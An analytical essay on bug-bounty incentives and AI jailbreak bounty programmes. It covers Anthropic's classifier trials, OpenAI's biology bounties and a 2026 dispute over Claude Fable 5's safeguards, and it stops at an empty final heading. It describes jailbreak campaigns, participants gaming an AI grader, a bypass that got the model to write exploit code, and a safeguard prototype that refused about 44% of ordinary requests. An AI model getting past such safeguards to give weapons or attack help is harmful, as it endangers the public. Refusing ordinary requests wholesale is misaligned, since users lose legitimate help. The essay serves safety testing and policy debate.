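Bug-bounty platforms had a problem with invalid reports long before AI could write them. HackerOne said 54% of reports on its platform were invalid before it introduced limits on hunters around 2015, and about 25% afterwards. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites these figures and models why hunters send reports they haven't checked.

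In the model, a hunter spends time *t* searching and finds *D*(*t*) suspected flaws, of which a share *Φ* are real. The hunter can then spend time *v* checking which ones. If each real flaw earns a bounty *b* and the hunter's time is worth *W* an hour, the hunter's gain is:

*bΦD*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*)

Checking takes the hunter time but earns nothing, because the company pays for the same real flaws whether or not the hunter removes the false ones, so the hunter doesn't check.

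Suppose a hunter has 100 suspected flaws, 20 of them real, and the bounty is $500 per real flaw. Sending all 100 earns $10,000. Checking them first, at a cost of $50 each, would leave the hunter with $5,000. But if the company deducted $100 for every invalid report, sending everything would earn only $2,000. Any deduction above $62.50 would make checking first more profitable.

Laszka and colleagues compared this kind of deduction with a minimum accuracy for each hunter and a limit on how many reports each may send. They calculated how much each policy could increase the company's net benefit when all the hunters were good at checking and when only some were.

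| Policy | All good at checking | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on the number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best with a mixed group of hunters because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile, while a minimum accuracy applies the same standard to everyone. A limit on the number of reports is the riskiest policy because a slightly too strict limit can leave the company worse off than having no policy. In the model, all three policies can drive hunters away if the bounty is low. GitHub took this risk when it lowered its public rates and set a minimum record for hunters at the same time.

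The percentages come from illustrative numbers, not from real programmes. The model also assumes that hunters care only about money and can't escape their record. Neither assumption holds for curl. It received better reports after it stopped paying, and people it had banned could return with a new account.

### Filters and the people they exclude

An entry deposit is the filter closest to the deduction in the model. Schechter once proposed that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. With a $50 deposit, refunded for valid reports, someone whose report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000 would lose about $40 on average, while someone with a 60% chance would still gain $580. But a deposit excludes people who can't spare the money or can't easily pay across borders. It also discourages reports whose validity is debatable, as is common with jailbreaks, and a developer that keeps forfeited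 deposits has a reason to reject such reports. Stenberg decided against a fee because it would add administration and deter some people with genuine findings.

Reputation limits mainly exclude newcomers. HackerOne allows hunters who fall below GitHub's minimum to submit up to four initial reports. Even if one valid report were enough, a newcomer whose reports are valid 20% of the time would have a 41% chance of failing in four attempts. The limit is weakest against the careless senders it is meant to stop, because they can open new accounts and start again. *From Reviewers' Lens* studied 9,942 reports and found that established hunters had a slight advantage, so staff may also judge newcomers' reports a little more harshly.

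Invitation-only access saves the most checking, but it also reduces the variety of hunters the most. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment by Edmundson and others in which 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a randomly chosen half of the group would together have found all seven about 95% of the time. Newcomers also seem worth keeping, because they accounted for the growth in flaws reported to Google when it offered higher rewards.

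GitHub keeps its public programme open, so it doesn't lose all newcomers. But it pays them less than invited researchers, which gives them a reason to delay reports. Someone who has found two critical flaws could report one for $10,000, qualify for an invitation, and then report the other for $30,000. GitHub's users would remain exposed to the second flaw in the meantime.

Requiring a working proof is fairer to newcomers because reviewers judge the report instead of the person. But AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Stenberg says they used to be a complicated part of a hunter's work and now take a prompt or two, so a proof no longer shows that the hunter made much effort. It may also demonstrate an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The requirement also excludes people who notice a warning sign but can't turn it into an attack. For AI systems, that could include someone who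 sees a model behave deceptively once and can't reproduce it.

Proving that a flaw exists doesn't help if the developer has already excluded that kind of flaw. GitHub generally treats hidden instructions in text that a user chose to give an AI tool as the user's responsibility. This policy reduces the number of reports but also turns away hunters who study one of the main ways to attack AI agents.

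Automated triage could reduce the work without setting conditions for hunters. Suppose an AI system passes 90% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones. If 50 of 1,000 reports were valid, staff would receive 45 valid reports and 190 invalid ones. Checking these would take 470 hours instead of 2,000, or about 10 hours per valid report. But the system would also reject five valid reports among 765, and staff who checked 50 of the rejected reports at random would have only a 29% chance of finding any of the five. Those five might also describe the most unusual flaws, especially if the system makes the same mistakes as the company's other AI tools.

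curl has tried to get more people to do the checking instead of reducing the number who report. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked hunters to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can comment on the evidence, dispute the severity or propose a repair. This also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a valid report unnoticed. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix, so curl still handles high and critical flaws in private.

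## Bug bounties on AI models and their safeguards

A company that pays for jailbreaks has to decide what counts as one. Anthropic and OpenAI both give participants a short list of forbidden questions and pay for a method that gets the model to answer them. The list makes reports easier to judge than most bug reports. Anthropic has also published detailed results, which help show what a company can learn from failed attempts to break a safeguard.

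### Anthropic's first trial

The first trial tested two safeguard classifiers, one that checked what users typed and one that checked what Anthropic's model Claude wrote back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic recruited people through HackerOne to attack them. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic chose 405 to invite, mostly by having an AI model score the applications for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

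Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions its method got Claude to answer. An AI model graded each answer by comparing it with a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers. For most of the trial, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

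None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. This stricter result is less impressive than it looks because participants earned the money for answers with half that detail and had little reason to go further.

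Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading system and contained less useful information than their scores suggested. The lack of a winner is more convincing if the grader was too generous, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader could also score reports too low.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of the classifiers themselves, though a criminal could have exploited the same error.

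Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial success would be of limited use to an attacker, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But the steps may not be independent, since a method that works on one question may well work on similar ones. An attacker might also need help with only two or three steps.

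#### Counting the hours

Anthropic's blog post about the trial, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. The paper estimates 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the blog's figure is near the bottom of that range.

Anthropic estimated the hours by dividing its logs into short periods and counting a participant as working in any period in which they sent a query. It chose the length of the periods so that the estimates would match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Participants may have overstated their hours, so the true total could be lower.

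#### A safeguard that refused too much

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A classifier that refused every request would also have passed the trial, so the result showed only that Anthropic could stop universal jailbreaks by refusing so many ordinary requests that few users would accept it.

Anthropic then built a more lenient version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 183 participants had not attacked this version, and automated tests don't measure how well it would withstand people who devise new approaches when the old ones fail.

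### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a demonstration version of Claude. It was probably protected by the more lenient classifiers or something close to them. The task differed from the first trial in several ways:

| | First trial | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, selected from applicants | 339, open to anyone |
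| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four types of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission per report for most of the trial | Automatic grading during the challenge |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and two had used methods that were not universal.

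Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions by any method. It later decided to pay the other two, for a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total and results.

More than 339 people may have tried. A chart in Anthropic's post shows 339 people passing the first question, so the figure may exclude anyone who failed it.

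The automatic grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again. Most people resubmitted, so these errors probably did not change who won.

The lenient classifiers were probably weaker than the strict ones. But the public challenge also gave participants faster feedback and fewer questions to answer, so the two trials cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the classifiers.

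### A cheaper and stronger system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty testing of four systems, including a version of the original design. Participants again tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, for a top reward of between $25,000 and $35,000. The paper calls a flaw "high-risk" if it lets someone get answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

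| System | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | All eight questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | Four jailbreaks, at half detail |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | One jailbreak, at half detail |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None at full detail |
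| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None at half detail |

The final system first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, and sends suspicious chats to a separate classifier. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 44% for the first prototype. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. Its low refusal rate and low cost make it much more useful than the prototype, even if it is no harder to break.

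The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final system had the same rate of high-risk flaws as the original design, participants would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one such flaw in 198,000 queries. At the third system's rate, the chance would be 48%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns, and the systems protected different models.

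The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the original design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The design had survived thousands of hours of attack in its strictest form, but skilled people could break a later version in less than a working week. If a developer loosens a safeguard after testing, a clean result for the earlier version is little evidence that the new one is secure.

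### What it means when nobody finds a jailbreak

Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make an empty result even less likely. Setting e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives:

*r* = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

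If nobody succeeds in 1,000 hours, the upper bound on the jailbreak rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one per 333 hours. To show in this way that a jailbreak takes at least 10,000 hours on average, a company would need 30,000 hours of testing without a success.

The same method gives these bounds for Anthropic's trials:

| Trial | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | The rate could be as high as |
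|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,580 hours |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Final system of 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |

For the first trial, the uncertainty about the hours alone moves the bound from one per 1,080 hours to one per 2,480.

Participants found a universal jailbreak in the public challenge but none in the final system. However, they spent less than half as long on the final system, so the data allow a higher rate of universal jailbreaks for it than for the public challenge. If the final system were as easy to break as the public challenge appeared to be, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, participants would still have had a 63% chance of finding none. A result of "no universal jailbreak found" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of hours spent searching.

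#### Why the real risk could be higher

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but people learn as they go. All four successes in the public challenge came in the last two days of seven, so a test that stopped after five days would have found none. If people had been equally likely to succeed on any day, the chance of all four coming that late would have been about 0.7%. The timing may be partly because Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day.

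The bound also applies only to people as skilled as the participants. If experts did only 2% of the work in the first trial, or about 94 hours, the trial would be consistent with experts finding a universal jailbreak every 32 hours. Thousands more hours of work by beginners would do little to change this.

In a footnote about their third system, Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. This shows that a bounty can miss flaws that a few determined specialists find, though the footnote does not concern the final system.

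Tests also go out of date as attackers invent new methods, even when the safeguard doesn't change. The rate measured with earlier participants doesn't apply to an attacker using a method they hadn't thought of. The 2026 paper begins with two kinds of attack that the original design handled badly.

Hours are also becoming a poor measure of effort, because participants sent the final system about 114 queries an hour and an automated tool could send many more. The upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 66,000 queries, which might take a person months to send but software much less time. Companies that report both hours and queries give outsiders a better idea of how hard people tried.

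#### Why the real risk could be lower

Some features of the trials made the task easier than a real attack. Participants in the public challenge could use a grader to check whether they had succeeded. A person trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions by following them, which is much slower and more dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

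These differences matter most for attackers without expertise, whom the classifiers are mainly meant to stop. An expert could judge many of the answers without a grader. A patient attacker could also develop a method on a model with weaker monitoring before using it on the real target.

### What the companies offer

Anthropic now runs a continuous bounty for universal jailbreaks. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Applicants who pass a review get free access to a copy of the latest model and its classifiers. Anthropic also ran a bounty before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

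OpenAI has separate programmes for biology, safety and security, and their rewards are easy to confuse.

**Biology.** OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards for GPT-5 that September. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 to the first winner, but cut the questions to five and tested the model only in OpenAI's Codex Desktop coding app.

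On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the temporary rounds into a continuous private programme. The higher reward applied immediately to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. The announcement does not repeat the rule that only the first winner gets the full reward.

OpenAI's safety bug bounty programme, opened in March 2026, covers AI agents that attackers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

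**Security.** This programme covers ordinary software flaws in OpenAI's products. In 2024 the top reward was $20,000, and OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) raised it to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the latest increase, from November 2026. The top reward before bonuses is still $100,000, and only for exceptional findings. Other critical flaws in the main products earn up to $30,000. The typical hunter gains more from the higher rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, where the midpoint of the range more than quadrupled on average.

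| Programme | Top reward | Who can take part | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | $35,000 | Approved applicants | Anything except universal jailbreaks on biology |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Anything except universal jailbreaks on biology |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | The public | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 with bonuses | The public | What a model says, unless it affects security |
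| Google, AI products | $20,000 | The public | Jailbreaks and false statements by a model |

The Google figures come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written before OpenAI's July increase. Google pays the most for reports of attacks that make its AI take harmful actions or leak a user's private data, and it also accepts reports of attacks that steal a model. It does not pay for getting the AI to produce forbidden content, even if the content is dangerous.

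Microsoft's general bounty rules end all secrecy 30 days after a fix, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak programmes have no such time limit.

### Are the terms fair?

The forum post argues that the AI companies' programmes pay too little, keep too much secret and cover too few dangers. Its evidence is strongest on secrecy and scope.

#### Low rewards

The post reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six flaws, and that its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount it offers. OpenAI's systems may have few such flaws, which is the most likely explanation according to the post. Hunters may also not know about the programme, or OpenAI may be rejecting reports to save money. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026. If the later date is right, six rewards in a few months is less surprising.

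The jailbreak programmes offer much more, but few people earn it. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first trial, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. The public challenge paid an average of about $15 an hour, all of it to four winners. A developer on a browser security team costs around $75 an hour, based on a 2013 estimate by Finifter and colleagues. The trials were cheap for Anthropic, but most participants must have had reasons other than money to take part, such as curiosity or reputation.

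A fixed reward also becomes less attractive as the safeguard improves. A $50,000 reward is worth $100 an hour if a universal jailbreak takes 500 hours to find on average, but only $10 an hour if it takes 5,000, and at that rate skilled people will look for easier work. Paying for partial success and raising the reward over time both help. Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $35,000, and OpenAI's doubled in 2026.

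Google's experience suggests that raising rewards can work, since reports of flaws in its most important systems rose much faster than the rewards. But finding a biology jailbreak may take different skills from finding a software flaw, so Google's results don't show that $50,000 is enough for one.

#### Paying only the first winner

OpenAI's early biology rounds reserved the full reward for the first person to succeed. Suppose ten people each have an independent 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, so each has about a 9% chance of coming first. A $25,000 reward is then worth about $2,200 on average to each person, compared with $5,000 if OpenAI paid the full reward to everyone who found a distinct jailbreak.

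The rule keeps the cost predictable, and a company needs only one universal jailbreak to know that its safeguard has failed. But to repair the safeguard properly, it needs to know about other jailbreaks that work. Once someone has won, the remaining participants can hope only for a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. Anthropic's current rules are better suited to finding several jailbreaks because they pay for each new universal one.

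Anthropic's public challenge also offered each prize only to the first entrant to earn it. Under the original terms, two of the four successful entrants would have received nothing. Anthropic's extra payments were generous, but people deciding whether to spend a week on a future challenge cannot count on similar ones.

#### Secrecy

OpenAI's biology rounds of 2025 and 2026 put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to reveal the questions, the details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

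Developers have good reasons to keep some details of these bounties secret. A working universal jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, and the developer may need months to fix the weakness it exploits. The same jailbreak may also work on a competitor's model. If the test questions became public, a developer could train its model to refuse only those questions, and would need new ones for the next test.

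These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret forever. In its 2024 security rules, OpenAI aimed to let bug hunters publish their findings within 90 days. Jailbreaks may need a longer delay. But Anthropic's papers describe general types of attack on its classifiers, so the company evidently believes some publication is safe.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check Anthropic's decisions. The company awards bounties at its sole discretion, and its own AI models did much of the grading in the published trials. A participant whose jailbreak Anthropic rejects cannot show it to an outsider without permission. They also cannot use the work to get a job, as many hunters on HackerOne seem to want to do.

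Companies could solve part of the problem by publishing results without methods. For each round, they could state how many people took part, how long they spent, how many questions the best report answered and how much the company paid. Anthropic has published most of these figures for its trials. OpenAI's announcements of its biology rounds give the rewards and rules but not the results of earlier rounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has won the $25,000.

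#### Narrow scope

OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report these issues through a separate form, without payment, and promised a safe harbour for research within the rules. Jailbreaks are hard to fix, but OpenAI has since offered money for biology jailbreaks, so it evidently thinks a report can still be worth paying for.

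Setting the questions in advance makes such a programme manageable, because every participant knows what counts as success and staff do not have to argue about whether a given response is harmful. However, hunters then have no reason to look for dangers the questions don't cover. For example, a universal jailbreak that revealed how to make chemical weapons would not clearly qualify for either OpenAI's biology bounty or its safety bounty. Anthropic's first trial covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its 2026 programme is limited to biology.

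The post suggests rewarding almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and having an AI model grade the reports to save staff time. Anthropic's trials show that AI grading is possible but imperfect. The grader in the public challenge rarely gave a wrong result, but participants in the first trial learned to score points without getting much useful information. An open-ended programme would be harder to grade because there would be no answer from a model without safeguards to compare each report with. It might also attract so many weak reports that they overwhelm it, as happened with other bounties.

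A more modest change would be to add fixed challenges for other serious dangers, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and to pay a smaller sum for well-documented flaws outside those challenges. Companies could also let newcomers qualify by solving harmless test questions, as the post proposes, instead of requiring a record of earlier work. Vetting keeps out some people who might misuse what they learn, but choosing participants by past experience favours people who think alike.

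#### Letting someone else run the contest

An outside organiser can run a contest on several companies' models at once. Gray Swan relaunched such a contest in October 2026, with a focus on AI agents and $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Using the same tasks and grading for every model would make the results easier to compare than those of separate company programmes. An outside organiser also has less reason than a developer to dismiss an embarrassing report. However, Gray Swan may not be fully independent, since it has tested prototype classifiers for Anthropic and could want more work from the companies whose models it includes.

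## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed controls that led the company to withdraw the model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards. Several outside parties had already examined those safeguards, and they disagreed about whether the finding mattered.

### From launch to withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations that defend important software. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguard classifiers that pass suspicious requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

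At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, which is still consistent with a rate as high as about one every 333 hours. Outside testing organisations had not found a universal jailbreak either, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic warned that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

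Within days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that the hacker had used prompts to get past the model's own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. Outsiders had to judge the dispute from the hacker's screenshots and the company's review of its own product.

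The Amazon report had much greater consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about its findings on the evening of June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

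Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The source quoted by Fortune (2026) added that nobody had previously mentioned a national security threat to the company.

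The export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. They barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

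### The parties and their interests

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed people. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The order gave no details of the concern, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. It is also hard to regard the administration as a neutral judge, because it had been in a long conflict with Anthropic over how the company's models could be used.

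Government experts may not have shared the officials' alarm. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion. The department had imposed the controls while the old safeguards were in place.

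Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its newest model back on sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow finding, nobody could release new ones.

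Anthropic's argument has some merit because a stricter safeguard gives researchers more to bypass. The company had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, and it says Amazon's method got answers only to requests within this safety margin. If a competing model answers such requests freely, researchers have no bypass to report, even though an attacker gets the same help. Counting bypasses would therefore make the more cautious developer look worse.

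The code showing how to exploit a flaw is harder to dismiss. When describing the safeguards, Anthropic treats finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, but lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. Yet it called the output of Amazon's method routine defensive work. Both descriptions may be reasonable, since code that tests whether a repair works can look much like code that attacks the original flaw.

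Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers, so it stood to lose money if the government shut Fable 5 down. That makes its warning more credible than one from a company that would only gain. But Amazon also has government customers to please and cloud systems to protect. It told Axios only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. It remained unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5, when it first told Anthropic about the problem, and whether its researchers thought their finding justified export controls.

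Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, runs Luta Security, which helps organizations handle reports of flaws. Anthropic privately showed her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. In her view, the model had done what defenders need it to do every day, which is to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She added that the export controls would not cover foreign models, many of which would be as capable within months.

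She was well qualified to judge the report. She had helped renegotiate international export rules on hacking software, whose broad wording could have restricted defensive work, and she sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her, and a company looking for a lenient reviewer could also have found one favourable expert. She does not mention a fee, and it is not public whether Anthropic consulted anyone else.

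Officials had a different objection to her. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. The administration's view of her has no bearing on whether her technical judgment was right, but it shows why a reviewer needs the trust of both sides. The government might have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer it had helped to choose.

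Moussouris also predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defence. She was right that a fix would have a drawback, since the new classifier raised more false alarms, but it did block the reported method. The 99% figure does not show whether the classifier also stops other ways of getting the same help.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They wrote that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code for flaws in much the same way. The signatories knew the field well, but Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the others had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that many professionals want such tools for defence, but it is not an independent review of the finding.

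### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results of Amazon's method with other models, to test whether attackers could already get the same results elsewhere. If attackers could, the method gave them little that was new.

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Models that could do the same, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identified a number of software flaws | "Many less capable models", including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 |
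| Showed how to exploit one of them | All eight models named: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

The exploit looks unremarkable because Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, also reproduced it. But Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model needed. A model that succeeds on every attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds once in fifty, although both can be said to reproduce the result.

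No one else has published a repeat of this comparison. The open letter makes the same claim but reports no test. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers also tried their prompts on an Opus model, but Anthropic makes that model too.

The closest independent test was reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for which the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards of four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts to break them, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. The results appeared on July 29, four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier. They suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were strong by industry standards, but they do not show whether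 Amazon's method had been dangerous in June.

Repeating Anthropic's comparison would not show whether the bypass also unlocks abilities that only Mythos has, because a test cannot reveal those abilities if ordinary models can find every flaw in it. A tester would need to apply the same method to flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic may be right that the report revealed no Mythos-level abilities, but the government may still have had reason to worry that the method could reveal them on harder code. Neither has published a test that would settle this.

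### A draft scale for jailbreaks

A government can't sensibly withdraw every model that someone jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof, by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. Developers and governments therefore need to agree on how bad a jailbreak has to be before they act.

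Anthropic began drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In early July Anthropic published an early version, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
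| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | It works on one flaw | It works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

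The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the computed level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another open problem.

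In one of the published examples, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Every security scanner can already detect the flaw, so capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0, no matter how easy the jailbreak is to use.

Anthropic also imagines the same jailbreak in December 2021, when it assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. Capability gain is then above zero, so the other three axes count and the level is higher, even though the model does the same thing. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that works across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4, the top of the scale.

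If Anthropic's comparison is correct, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0. If the method can reach abilities that other models lack, its capability gain is above zero, and its simplicity raises the score further. The scale clarifies what the two sides needed to establish, but someone still has to test whether the method can reach such abilities.

When gain is measured against existing tools, five companies whose models all give attackers the same dangerous help can each point to the other four and score their own jailbreaks at zero. This method makes sense for deciding whether withdrawing one model would reduce the danger, but it is a poor way to judge whether the industry as a whole is safe.

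### Who should do the scoring

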